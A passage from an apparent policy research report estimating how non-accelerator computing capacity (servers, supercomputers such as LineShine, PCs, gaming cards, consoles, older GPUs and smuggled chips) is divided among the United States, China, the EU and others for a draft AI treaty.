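Electricity is a better check, because every working server uses it and utilities meter it. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, with the United States accounting for 45%, China 25% and Europe 15%.

These shares differ from server shares because they include the power used by AI hardware, which is a growing part of the total and is mostly in the United States. Subtracting AI's electricity according to each region's share of AI hardware gives a rough estimate of the power that goes to everything else. Epoch AI's shares for AI hardware were 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, and Europe may have about 5%. The result depends on how much electricity AI hardware used in 2024, so the table shows results for three possible values.

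| Share of non-AI data-centre electricity, 2024 | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI used 10% of all data-centre electricity | 42% | 27% | 16% |
| If AI used 20% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| If AI used 30% | 33% | 31% | 19% |
| Server share in 2023 from CAICT's figures | 36% | 28% | about 19% |

The estimates agree well. For any plausible value, the American share is between a third and two-fifths, and China's is within a few percentage points of 29%. CAICT's 2023 shares for both countries fall within these ranges, but its 2020 figure of 43% for the United States would be at or above the top of the American range.

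The check has two weaknesses. Data centres also use electricity for cooling, storage and networks, and old servers use more per operation than new ones, so countries with older machines look larger than they are. The data are also not wholly independent of CAICT's. In the United States, for example, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in its 2024 report that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, in line with the IEA's figure. But the laboratory also starts from records of server shipments and multiplies by the power each type of machine draws, so errors in those records would skew both kinds of estimate in the same direction.

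China's own figure for data-centre electricity use is much higher than the IEA's. The country's 8.1 million standard data-centre racks used 150 TWh in 2023, according to CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024 年）* (2024), a report on energy use in computing. The IEA's 25% comes to only 104 TWh, even though it is for a later year. If 150 TWh were right, China would have nearly as much data-centre activity as the United States, and its server share could be well above 28%.

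CAICT's higher figure may be closer to what Chinese data centres could draw than to what they did draw. A "standard rack" in Chinese statistics is 2.5 kilowatts, and about 60% of rack space was in use in 2023. Multiplying 8.1 million racks by 2.5 kilowatts, by 60% and by the hours in a year gives 106 TWh for the computers. Adding 50% for cooling and other overheads gives about 160 TWh, close to CAICT's figure. But this calculation assumes that every occupied rack runs at full rated power all year, and ordinary servers are nearly idle much of the time. At two-thirds of rated power, the total including overheads would be about 106 TWh, which is what the IEA found. The two electricity figures can therefore describe the same stock of machines, though CAICT's analysts may not have calculated theirs this way.

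Counts of racks and electricity will also become less useful for estimating general-purpose server capacity. China had more than 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), 70% more than two years earlier. Sales of general-purpose servers barely rose over the same period. Most of the new racks must therefore be for AI hardware, and an estimate based on rack counts would overstate the growth in general-purpose capacity.

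### A range for the European Union

The best estimate of data centre electricity use in the European Union comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Union's research service, which put it at 45 to 65 TWh in 2022 for the 27 member states. The IEA reports that world use has grown by about 12% a year, which implies roughly 330 TWh in 2022. Based on that figure, the Union's share was 14% to 20%. AI hardware used little of the total in 2022, so this share needs less correction for AI than a 2024 share would.

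The IEA's figures give a slightly lower estimate. In the table above, Europe has 16% to 19% of non-AI electricity, and if the EU accounts for three-quarters of that, its share is 12% to 14%. The calculation from CAICT's shares also gave 14%. A range of 12% to 20% covers all three estimates, and the middle is more likely than either end.

| General-purpose servers, end of 2023 | Likely share of the world | EFLOPS (FP32) |
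|---|---|---|
| United States | 33–42% | 165–210 |
| China | 27–31% | 135–155 |
| European Union | 12–20% | 60–100 |
| Japan | about 5% | about 25 |

The ranges for the United States and China come from the electricity table. They would be wider if servers lasted longer in one country than in the other, or if companies in one country bought much faster machines. Japan's figure has no independent check and could easily be wrong by half.

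Ordinary servers are spread more evenly among countries than AI chips. The United States has about seven times as much AI capacity as China, by Epoch AI's estimates, but only 10% to 50% more server capacity. The European Union has a very small share of AI hardware but perhaps half as much server capacity as China.

The European Union's 60 to 100 EFLOPS is divided among its member states. Germany produces about a quarter of the Union's economic output. If it also has a quarter of the servers, it has 15 to 25 EFLOPS, at most about as much as Japan. Ireland's data centres used 5.3 TWh of electricity in 2022, according to the Central Statistics Office, or roughly a tenth of the Union's total. On that basis, Ireland has 5 to 12 EFLOPS of general-purpose servers, equivalent to several thousand H100s.

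## Supercomputers by country

Supercomputers, unlike ordinary servers, have a public ranking that names individual machines. The TOP500, published every June and November since 1993, lists the speed and country of the 500 fastest machines whose owners send in a result. On the November 2026 list, the United States has about 40% of the total speed, the European Union 25%, China 12% and Japan 7%. China's figure is the least reliable of the four. It was about 2% in mid-2025, and a single new machine accounts for nearly all of the rise.

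### What the TOP500 measures

Owners enter a machine in the list by running High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves one large system of linear equations in FP64. LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place, solved a system of 37.6 million equations (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n³ operations, in this case 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At LineShine's measured speed of 2.198 EFLOPS, the run lasted about four and a half hours. The list ranks machines by measured speed, and the figures below are measured speeds unless described as peaks.

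Linpack, like AI training, consists largely of multiplying matrices, but it requires 64-bit numbers, which AI training doesn't need. A machine's rank is therefore a poor guide to its use for AI. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan, built from Nvidia's B200 accelerators, ranked 21st in June 2026 with 0.135 EFLOPS, while Fugaku ranked ninth with 0.442. On HPL-MxP, a version of the test that allows shorter number formats for most of the work, CHIE-4 reached 3.3 EFLOPS and Fugaku 2.0, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

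Entry to the Top500 list is voluntary. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the entrants as the machines that "happened to submit benchmark results". Some owners choose not to enter. The University of Illinois never entered Blue Waters, one of the fastest American machines of its day, because its managers thought the list's benchmark, Linpack, was a bad measure of scientific usefulness.

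TOP500's checks are light. For some systems, it asks the supplier to put it in touch with the site so that it can verify the details. Owners can also leave out many details. In the full June list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), the entry for Microsoft's Eagle, the seventh-fastest machine, gives the country as the United States but omits the town and power consumption.

### National shares in 2026

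The United States had 162 systems on the June TOP500 list, Japan 44, Germany 41 and China 30, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). On the November list, the United States had 163 and China had 18, which put China seventh, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) puts the combined performance of all 500 systems at 18.73 EFLOPS in June and 19.57 EFLOPS in November.

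Counts of systems are a poor measure of capacity, since the top machine is about 770 times as fast as the one in last place. Shares of performance have to be estimated, but the estimate can be fairly good because a few machines account for so much of the total. The 19 fastest systems in June had 11.7 EFLOPS, or 63% of the total. The only two large newcomers to join them in November were HANGANG in South Korea, with 0.343 EFLOPS, and Lux at Oak Ridge in the United States, with 0.221 EFLOPS.

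The estimates below use the measured speeds of these machines and assume that the rest, except those in China, average about 0.015 EFLOPS each. Apart from LineShine, China's machines are mostly old and had a combined speed of less than 0.3 EFLOPS in mid-2025.

| | Systems, June 2026 | Systems, November 2026 | EFLOPS, November (estimated) | Share of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 162 | 163 | 7.8 | 40% |
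| European Union | about 115–135 | similar | 4.9 | 25% |
| China | 30 | 18 | 2.4 | 12% |
| Japan | 44 | similar | 1.4 | 7% |
| All others | about 130–150 | similar | 3.1 | 16% |

If the smaller American machines were really a quarter faster or slower than average, the American share would move by about three percentage points.

The European Union's row starts from the Belgrade institute's count of about 154 systems in Europe, including the United Kingdom. Probably 20 to 40 of these belong to the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and other non-members. The exact number has little effect on the Union's total capacity, because most of that capacity is in seven machines with a combined 3.05 EFLOPS in June.

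Four of the seven were bought jointly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking: JUPITER in Germany (1.000 EFLOPS), LUMI in Finland (0.380), Leonardo in Italy (0.241) and MareNostrum 5 in Spain (0.175). Two newer EuroHPC machines, DAEDALUS in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden, are in the top 50, for which the cutoff in June was 0.05 EFLOPS. EuroHPC machines account for about two-fifths of the Union's performance. The Italian energy firm Eni owns another fifth through HPC6 and HPC7, which total 1.05 EFLOPS. Together with Leonardo, they give Italy more capacity than Germany has in JUPITER.

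All seven get most of their speed from GPUs, so very little of the European Union's supercomputing belongs in a total for non-accelerator compute. That would change if a treaty left out older GPUs, because LUMI and HPC6 use AMD's MI250X, a chip from 2021, and Leonardo uses Nvidia's A100. The largest machine with older GPUs is Frontier in the United States, which ranks third and also uses the MI250X. It reached 11.4 EFLOPS on the mixed-precision test, about as much as 11,500 H100s at peak. If the treaty covered only chips from the H100 onwards, Frontier would leave more computing capacity uncovered than any CPU-only machine on the list.

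### Machines that run on CPUs alone

In November, 291 systems on the list had accelerators, up from 276 in June. The other 209 run on CPUs alone, and most are slow. Only two of June's 19 fastest machines, LineShine and Fugaku, have no accelerators.

The third large CPU-only machine is Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, the world's fastest from 2016 to 2018, with 0.093 EFLOPS. Each of its processors has 4 control cores and 256 simple arithmetic cores. This design partly resembles an accelerator, but the processors run the whole machine without separate CPUs and were built for scientific work, so they count here as CPUs.

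These three machines total 2.73 EFLOPS. The remaining 206 add between 0.6 and 3.0 EFLOPS. The lower limit is their total if each only just qualified for the list, at 0.0029 EFLOPS, and the upper limit is their total if each was as fast as the average machine outside the top ranks. The true figure is probably nearer the lower limit, because owners now buy accelerators for most fast machines. The table divides the 206 among countries in proportion to the number of systems each has on the whole list.

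| CPU-only machines, November 2026 | EFLOPS (FP64) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.3–2.4 | 41–70% |
| Japan | 0.5–0.7 | 12–15% |
| United States | 0.2–1.0 | 6–17% |
| European Union | 0.1–0.8 | 4–13% |
| All others | 0.2–0.9 | 5–16% |

If GPU machines are excluded, the United States no longer leads, and China probably has more than half of the remaining capacity. But most of China's share comes from one machine, LineShine, which is counted only because its owners chose to enter it in the ranking. Without it, China's share would be only 5% to 10%.

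### LineShine

LineShine entered the TOP500 list at number one in June 2026 as "a previously unlisted system", according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center built the machine, which is housed in the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) names Lu Yutong, a professor there, as the chief designer. Work on the hardware began in 2023. The machine became public at a conference in Shenzhen in April 2026, and its builders kept adding cabinets until mid-June.

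Its 2.198 EFLOPS made up 11.7% of the June total and 11.2% of November's. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, has 1.809.

LineShine is a CPU-only system, according to Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500, and the organisers' announcement. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) also reports that, unlike the other four exascale machines, it has no accelerators of any kind. The test results are consistent with this. The other four machines, which have GPUs, ran 8 to 12 times faster on the mixed-precision test than on ordinary Linpack, while LineShine ran only 3.6 times faster, reaching 7.92 EFLOPS and fourth place.

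The processor is the LX2, a Chinese design with 304 Arm-based cores. The machine is built from 22,680 nodes with two processors each, for a total of 45,360 processors and the 13,789,440 cores on the list. Dongarra gives the peak speeds.

| Number format | One LX2 processor | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 TFLOP/s | 2.7 EFLOPS |
| FP32 | 120.6 TFLOP/s | 5.4 EFLOPS |
| FP16 | 241.2 TFLOP/s | 11 EFLOPS |

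An LX2 has about a quarter of the peak FP16 speed of an H100, and LineShine as a whole has the peak FP16 speed of about 11,000 H100s. That is almost 700 times the speed at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a cluster to be registered. An LX2 draws 690 watts, about the same as an H100, so LineShine needs roughly four times as much electricity as H100s would for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic.

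LineShine's processor, the LX2, is hard to classify. Unlike Fugaku's processor, it has both of the physical features that Scher and colleagues would use to identify an AI chip: 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in the package and a matrix unit in every core. An inspector using those features would call it an AI chip, but a treaty that listed chips by name or intended market might leave it out, since its makers present it as a processor for science. This report counts LineShine as non-accelerator compute because of that stated purpose, but the distinction is slight, and Dongarra expects more machines to have matrix circuits built into their CPUs.

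LineShine's software is compatible with PyTorch, the usual toolkit for training AI models, and Dongarra says it supports both training and inference (running a finished model). The reported AI work on LineShine is scientific. One group used 20,000 nodes to run an AI model of the atmosphere at a resolution of one kilometre. Another combined reinforcement learning with physical simulation to screen ten trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. A third trains models of the forces between atoms. These have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), compared with 671 billion in the language model DeepSeek-V3.

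There is no public report of a large language model trained on LineShine. Its designers have tuned the calculation of attention, a central step in such models, and report that it runs nearly 14 times faster on average than the best earlier method. Because this improves only one step, it doesn't show what utilisation a full training run would achieve. Tom's Hardware argues that LineShine and the AMD-based machines behind it aren't competing for the same work, since AMD builds its chips for mixed-precision AI arithmetic. That fairly describes what each design does best, but it doesn't rule out training on LineShine, which has about the same measured mixed-precision speed as JUPITER, a machine built with Nvidia accelerators.

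### How China left the list

China once had more machines on the TOP500 than any other country. In November 2019 it had 227 and the United States had 118, but the US machines accounted for more of the list's total performance, 37.8% compared with 31.9%, according to the technology site CDRinfo.

| | Chinese systems | China's share of performance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 227 | 31% |
| November 2019 | 227 | 31.9% |
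| November 2021 | 173 | – |
| June 2025 | – | about 2% |
| June 2026 | 30 | about 13% |
| November 2026 | 18 | about 12% |

Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting supercomputers. TechSpot (2026) dates the change to 2023 and attributes it to worsening relations with the United States. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), a blog post, says that China submitted no new supercomputer after 2016. Neither date fits all the evidence. China's count was still growing in 2019, so the 2016 date can only apply to the large state-built machines. For the 2023 date, the problem is that 54 Chinese systems had already left the list by November 2021.

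American sanctions are a likely reason. In April 2021, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputing centres, including those in Shenzhen and Wuxi. A TOP500 entry lists a machine's processor and number of cores, which could help American officials identify suppliers. Even for LineShine, the Chinese side has not stated the LX2's manufacturer or production process, as Dongarra notes.

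Part of the decline came from old machines dropping off the list, not from secrecy. Of the 28 systems that dropped off in November 2026, 14 were in China and 24 had only CPUs, mostly Intel models from 2017 to 2019, according to an analysis in 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算*. The 14 Chinese systems are enough to account for China's fall from 30 systems to 18.

The 2019 figures also overstated China's supercomputing capacity, because Chinese internet and service companies had entered many clusters of commercial servers that could pass Linpack but were used for websites and databases. These companies have now almost stopped submitting systems. China's only new entry in November 2026 was a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese CPUs and accelerators. Much of China's listed performance disappeared with the commercial clusters, but none of them were real supercomputers, and CAICT's count of general-purpose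 servers includes most of them.

### The machines China never submitted

CDRinfo reported in 2018 that China planned to build three exascale machines. According to most outside accounts, two of them exist, but neither has appeared on the list.

The better documented system is a successor to TaihuLight, usually called OceanLight, which has operated since about 2021. Western press reports that year put its Linpack speed at just over one exaflop/s, which would have made it the fastest machine in the world. The reports relied on unnamed sources, but published research supports them. A Chinese team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum computer on this new Sunway machine at 1.2 exaflop/s in FP32 and 4.4 exaflop/s in mixed precision. In 2022, researchers from Tsinghua University and other institutions described using it to train language models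 with trillions of parameters at over one exaflop/s. They demonstrated that the software worked at that scale but did not complete a full training run.

The same press reports gave Tianhe-3, from the National University of Defense Technology, a speed similar to OceanLight's or somewhat higher. Its Matrix-3000 processor combines general-purpose cores with a much larger number of arithmetic cores, so, like AMD's MI300A, it may count as an accelerator. The third machine was to come from Sugon, a computer maker that lost access to American technology in 2019. It is unclear whether the machine was ever finished.

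Together, the two machines might have 2.3 EFLOPS. Adding them would roughly double China's total to 4.7 EFLOPS and raise its share from 12% to about 21%, not far behind the European Union. Adding only OceanLight to the CPU-only group would raise China's share of that group from 41–70% to 50–77%.

CAICT's estimate offers a partial check. It put China's share of the world's supercomputing at 20% for 2023, well above China's share of TOP500 performance that year. CAICT supplements the TOP500 with a separate Chinese ranking and manufacturers' data, so it can include machines that their owners never submitted. The TOP500 machines totaled about 7 EFLOPS at the end of 2023. China would have needed about 1.7 EFLOPS to hold 20% of that total plus its own unlisted machines, but it had only a few tenths of an EFLOPS on the list.

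The difference is a little more than one exascale machine. If CAICT had counted both machines at their reported speeds, China's share would have been nearly 30%. CAICT may have left one out, or the press reports may have overstated their speeds. CAICT doesn't publish a list of the machines behind its figure, so there is no way to tell. The figure is still useful because it comes from a Chinese institute with access to domestic data and is several times higher than the TOP500's.

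### Whether the list understates other countries too

The TOP500 is a lower bound for China's supercomputing capacity because owners choose whether to submit their machines. The owners of at least one very large Chinese machine kept it off the list for five years, and LineShine's owners could have kept theirs off too. TOP500 (2026) notes that no other big Chinese system was reported in November, but that is weak evidence about what China has built.

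A country's listed capacity is a lower bound on its total, but its listed share may be higher than its true share, because other countries have unlisted machines too. The largest omissions are American. Nearly all the big AI clusters belong to companies that don't submit them to the TOP500, and five American cloud companies control about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an Epoch AI estimate that 翁 cites. The TOP500's organisers say that growth has moved to these "AI factories". If every computer were eligible, the American share would be far above 40%. But these clusters consist of accelerators, so they don't affect how non-accelerator compute is divided.

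Secrecy leaves less of a gap in the list than one might expect, at least for the nuclear weapons laboratories. El Capitan, which is used for secret work on the American stockpile, is second on the list. Intelligence agencies, however, publish nothing about their supercomputers. If they had one as fast as El Capitan, the American share would rise from 40% to about 45%, and a recent machine of that size would very probably use GPUs.

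The list is close to complete for the European Union's public machines. EuroHPC buys with public money and publishes what it buys, and the Belgrade institute reports that every operational EuroHPC supercomputer is on the list. Japan has also entered its national machines. Russia also discloses little, and it is the other country where the list may miss a lot.

Private companies everywhere have become less willing to take part in the list, and the number of industrial systems on it fell from 258 in November 2021 to 146 five years later. This matters less than it seems for CPU-only machines, because an unlisted cluster at a bank or oil company usually consists of ordinary servers, which already appear in the shipment data behind CAICT's totals. Adding such clusters to the supercomputer total would count them twice.

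China's state machines differ because their processors are not sold on the open market. Surveys of server sales probably miss the LX2 and Sunway chips altogether, so a machine built from them can be absent from both sets of figures. LineShine at its peak speed and OceanLight at its best published speed together equal about 15,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of the combined speed of China's general-purpose servers in 2023, which equaled about 140,000 H100s. But the two machines' capacity is concentrated in two buildings, on networks designed to make thousands of processors work on one problem, and the state already controls it.

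## Personal computers, games consoles and older GPUs by country

Personal devices once held nearly all of the world's general-purpose computing capacity. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, surveyed 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007 and measured computing capacity in instructions per second. According to research notes that Naik compiled for MIRI, they attributed 66% of the installed capacity in 2007 to PCs, 25% to games consoles, 6% to mobile phones, 3% to servers and mainframes, and 0.03% to supercomputers.

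Installed capacity is what the machines could do if they ran at full speed all the time. Most PCs stand idle, and Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6% to 9% of PC capacity. When they adjusted for how heavily people use each kind of machine, PCs had a 52% share, servers 11% and supercomputers 4%. Installed capacity is the better measure for a treaty, because people may later use machines that are now idle.

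The 2007 shares leave out graphics chips, which the census grouped with other special-purpose processors. That group did 97% of the world's computation by 2007. The shares therefore show how ordinary processors were spread among devices, but they are of little use for estimating today's amounts, because graphics chips now provide much of a PC's capacity.

A later world estimate covers GPUs but not CPUs. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) multiplies each year's spending on GPUs by the computing speed a dollar bought that year, then subtracts the chips that have probably failed. Its best guess is 3,950 EFLOPS in FP32, assuming that chips last six years on average. That is about eight times CAICT's total for the world's general-purpose servers in 2023. Nearly all of it must be consumer hardware, because a million A100s would supply only about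 20 EFLOPS in FP32.

That guess has a range of 1,400 to 7,710 EFLOPS. The low figure assumes that GPUs last three years, and the high figure assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. The spending data are also weak, because they come from paywalled market reports and AI Impacts could not establish exactly what each report counted. The totals seem to include the graphics circuits built into laptops and Apple devices, which would partly explain why they are so large.

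AI Impacts did not divide its total by country, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2007 census country by country. *Information Societies or “ICT Equipment Societies?”* provides a method, which is to multiply the number of consumer devices by their performance. Hilbert (2013), in *Technological information inequality*, used more than 1,100 sources to study international inequality in information capacity, including instructions per second. The later and larger country dataset in Hilbert (2019), *Digital Data Divide Database*, covers 168 countries up to 2017 but contains only telecommunications, probably because telecoms companies report their subscriptions to regulators, while nobody registers PCs. Market research firms have the best counts of PCs and sell this data.

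### Building a national PC figure

A rough national figure needs only two numbers:

PC capacity = PCs in use × average speed of a PC

The number of PCs in use can be estimated from sales and how long a PC lasts. The market research firm IDC counted about 350 million PCs shipped worldwide in 2021, the peak year, and about 260 million in 2024. Sales totaled roughly 1.4 billion over the five years to 2025 and roughly 1.7 billion over the six years to 2025. Microsoft reports more than 1.4 billion active Windows devices, and Macs and Chromebooks probably bring the total to between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. That is five to six years of sales, so the average PC stays in use for about that long.

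Americans have bought about 70 million PCs a year recently. Chinese buyers have averaged about 45 million, but sales there are falling towards 40 million. Sales in the European Union are harder to estimate because market researchers report on regions, such as Western Europe, that do not follow its borders. About 45 million a year is a reasonable assumption, but it could be wrong by 10 million.

| | PCs sold per year, approximate | PCs in use | EFLOPS (FP32) |
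|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 million | 350–420 million | 350–840 |
| China | 45 million | 225–400 million | 225–600 |
| European Union | 45 million | 225–270 million | 225–540 |

The American figure amounts to slightly more than one PC per resident. This is plausible because many office workers and schoolchildren there have one machine for work or school and another at home.

China's range is wider because household surveys point to more PCs than sales do. China's statistics office finds roughly one computer for every two of the country's nearly 500 million households, or about 250 million home PCs. That is close to the whole total that sales imply, before adding PCs in offices, schools and internet cafés. Chinese owners must be keeping many PCs for longer than six years. These extra machines add little computing capacity for their number. If there are 130 million of them and each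 has half a TFLOP/s, they add 65 EFLOPS.

Household surveys work less well for the United States. The Census Bureau asks whether a household has a desktop or laptop, and about four-fifths do. It does not ask how many, so its data give only a minimum of a little over 100 million home PCs. Neither country's household survey covers PCs at work.

### How fast an average PC is

CAICT suggested in 2021, only as an illustration, that two million mainstream notebooks provide one EFLOPS, or 0.5 TFLOP/s each. This figure was reasonable for a typical laptop of the time, whose CPU and built-in graphics each delivered a few tenths of a TFLOP/s.

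That figure is now too low. If PCs improved by 15% a year, as Chinese servers did, it would have reached 1 TFLOP/s by 2026, and built-in graphics have improved faster. Apple's first M1 laptops, from late 2020, have about 2.6 TFLOP/s, and Intel's better laptop chips since late 2023 have more than 4. Many cheap and older machines remain below 1. A fair range for the average PC in use is 1 to 2 TFLOP/s, which the table uses for all three rows, except for the oldest Chinese machines.

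At those speeds, 500 to 1,000 PCs match the peak performance of one H100. This calculation doesn't address whether scattered PCs could work together on one training run, and a government controls few of them.

Newer laptops also have a small processor for running AI models. Microsoft requires Copilot+ PCs to have one that can perform at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 2% of an H100's rate in that format. An FP32 total excludes these processors. That is reasonable for now when estimating training capacity, because they are designed to run trained models and mostly do whole-number arithmetic. But counting 8-bit operations would give a much larger PC total, which would grow every year.

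### Gaming cards

A small share of PCs holds most of the graphics capacity. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks graphics hardware, has counted about 30 to 50 million desktop graphics cards shipped each year since 2020. At 40 million a year, six years of shipments come to 240 million cards, enough for about one PC in six. Nvidia's GTX 1650, a cheap card from 2019, has about 3 TFLOP/s in FP32, the popular RTX 3060 about 13 and the RTX 5090 about 105.

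At an average of 10 TFLOP/s, 240 million graphics cards have 2,400 EFLOPS. That total might be 2,000 EFLOPS if the average card is slower, and could rise to 4,000 if gaming laptops, which aren't in the desktop count, are included. The figures would be about twice as high in FP16, since most of these cards have matrix circuits that double their speed in the shorter format. The other five-sixths of the world's PCs, at 1.5 TFLOP/s each, have about 1,900 EFLOPS.

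Dividing this total among countries is much harder than dividing PCs. Every available proxy has a bias, and the biases point in different directions.

Shipments are the most direct evidence, but public figures usually cover the whole world. Company accounts are a less reliable guide to where products go than they appear. Nvidia's report for the year to January 2025 attributes 18% of its revenue to Singapore because customers handle invoices there, but less than 2% of its revenue came from products shipped there. Customs records are also a poor guide to where graphics cards end up, since factories in China assemble many of them for export and many more cross borders inside finished PCs.

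Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, publishes a monthly survey of its users' hardware. The survey is a very good source on which graphics cards people own, but it does not report countries, so analysts use the language setting instead. Simplified Chinese usually accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the sample. In February 2025 its share jumped by about 20 percentage points to half the sample, then fell back the next month. Computer ownership could not have changed that much in a month, so the change must have come from the sample. Steam's owner, Valve, had acknowledged in 2018 that the survey counted users of Asian internet cafés too often. English is an even poorer guide to the United States, because people in dozens of countries set their software to English.

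Steam also publishes download traffic by country, but this measures bytes rather than computers. A player with a fast connection who tries many large games counts for more than one who plays a single old game for years. An internet café in China may download a game once and copy it to a hundred PCs, so the figures understate the number of PCs there. Chinese players also use domestic services such as Tencent's WeGame, whose traffic is not in Steam's figures.

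Counts of gamers are the least useful way to estimate a country's share of PCs, consoles and older GPUs. China has more than 600 million gamers by its industry association's count, about three times as many as the United States, but most of them play on phones and own no graphics card.

Steam's language data probably overstate China's share, and its download data understate it. Shares of PC sales lie between the two, at about a quarter for the United States and a sixth each for China and the European Union. They do not account for differences in taste and income, so the ranges used here are wide. A share of 20% to 30% gives the United States 400 to 1,200 EFLOPS, 15% to 30% gives China 300 to 1,200 EFLOPS, and 15% to 20% gives the European Union 300 to 800 EFLOPS. Because the ranges overlap, they do not show whether the United States or China has more.

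US export controls have made little difference to this total. They have kept the RTX 4090 out of China since late 2023, but Nvidia has sold a slightly slower version there, and few gamers anywhere own the top card.

### Games consoles

Sony had sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles by late 2025. Each has about 10 TFLOP/s, so together they have over 800 EFLOP/s. Microsoft no longer publishes its console sales, but outside estimates of around 30 million current Xboxes would bring the world total to about 1,100 EFLOP/s. Older consoles and Nintendo's add less because each is much slower.

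Sony does not publish sales by country, so any split by country would be guesswork. The United States is the largest market and probably holds at least a quarter of the console total. China's share is likely to be small for its population, because the government banned console sales from 2000 until the mid-2010s and players used PCs and phones instead. Consoles run only software their makers have approved, so their capacity is the least available of any in this class, although it was a quarter of the 2007 total.

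### Older data-centre GPUs

There are far fewer old data-centre chips than gaming cards, but companies and universities keep them together in buildings with fast networks. The most important are Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, and A100, released in 2020.

Quarterly figures in Epoch AI's sales database total about 896,000 A100s for 2022 and 2023, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Nvidia also sold about 121,000 A800s, a version with slower links between chips that it made for China after the 2022 export controls. The database does not cover the A100's first year and a half. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2022 was about 70% of the next year's, which suggests it sold roughly 600,000 A100s in 2020 and 2021. The world total would then be about 1.6 million chips of this generation, or 510,000 H100-equivalents.

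Chinese customers likely bought 10% to 20% of A100s before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners. By the estimate above, Nvidia had sold about 1.2 million by then, so that share is 120,000 to 240,000 chips. Adding the A800s gives 240,000 to 360,000 chips, or 75,000 to 115,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI also estimates that China has officially bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute since 2022. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with later export controls, supplied about 220,000 of that. According to the sales data, the H800, the Chinese version of the H100, supplied 116,000. The A800s account for 38,000 and the A100s of early 2022 for another 19,000 to 37,000. Together these come to between 393,000 and 411,000, which is consistent with Epoch AI's total. Only about a sixth of China's official Nvidia capacity since 2022 is of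 the A100 generation.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing capacity, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere, but many of the slow chips are recent. Nvidia began selling the H20 in 2024, and it has only 15% of an H100's speed because US rules required a slow chip. About 1.5 million H20s went to China, and a treaty that listed chips by generation would very probably count them.

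The nearest figure for the American share of A100s is Epoch AI's 72% of all AI compute since 2022, but newer chips make up most of that total. If the United States has 55% to 75% of A100s, that is 260,000 to 350,000 H100-equivalents. The European Union might have 5% to 10%, or 25,000 to 45,000. Leonardo in Italy alone has close to 14,000 A100-class chips.

Some of these chips have failed or been scrapped. AI Impacts cites research on one American supercomputer, Titan, which implies that chips last about three years in a data centre. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023 but will retire nothing in 2026 because demand for older GPUs is so strong. Lowering the bottom of each range by a third allows for these losses.

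The V100 is harder to count because Epoch's Nvidia data begin in 2022, but Nvidia's revenue gives an upper limit. Its data-centre business had revenue of just under $8 billion in the three fiscal years to January 2020, and a V100 cost at least about $8,000. Nvidia can hardly have sold more than a million V100s in that time, equivalent to about 125,000 H100s, and the true number is probably well below that. The cloud-region census found V100s in much of China's public cloud, but it did not count chips.

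Data on Chinese chips of the same age are incomplete, because Epoch's figures start in 2024 for Huawei and omit smaller Chinese designers. By those figures, Huawei sold about 100,000 Ascend 910B chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024. A 910B is newer than an A100 but only slightly faster, at 0.35 H100-equivalents. Together, those sales come to 106,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as all China's A100s and A800s. Whether that capacity counts as legacy depends on whether negotiators define legacy chips by date or by speed. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of rated AI capacity in China, so the choice would affect China more than any other country.

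### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling could change China's total more than any of these older chips could. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two routes to estimate a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method of estimating how many chips were smuggled into China starts with those that went missing elsewhere. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Two cases make up most of this total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, worth about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. Epoch discounts these allegations because most have not been tested in court and some of the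 chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected cases. Its median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of about 10% to 80%. This method gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

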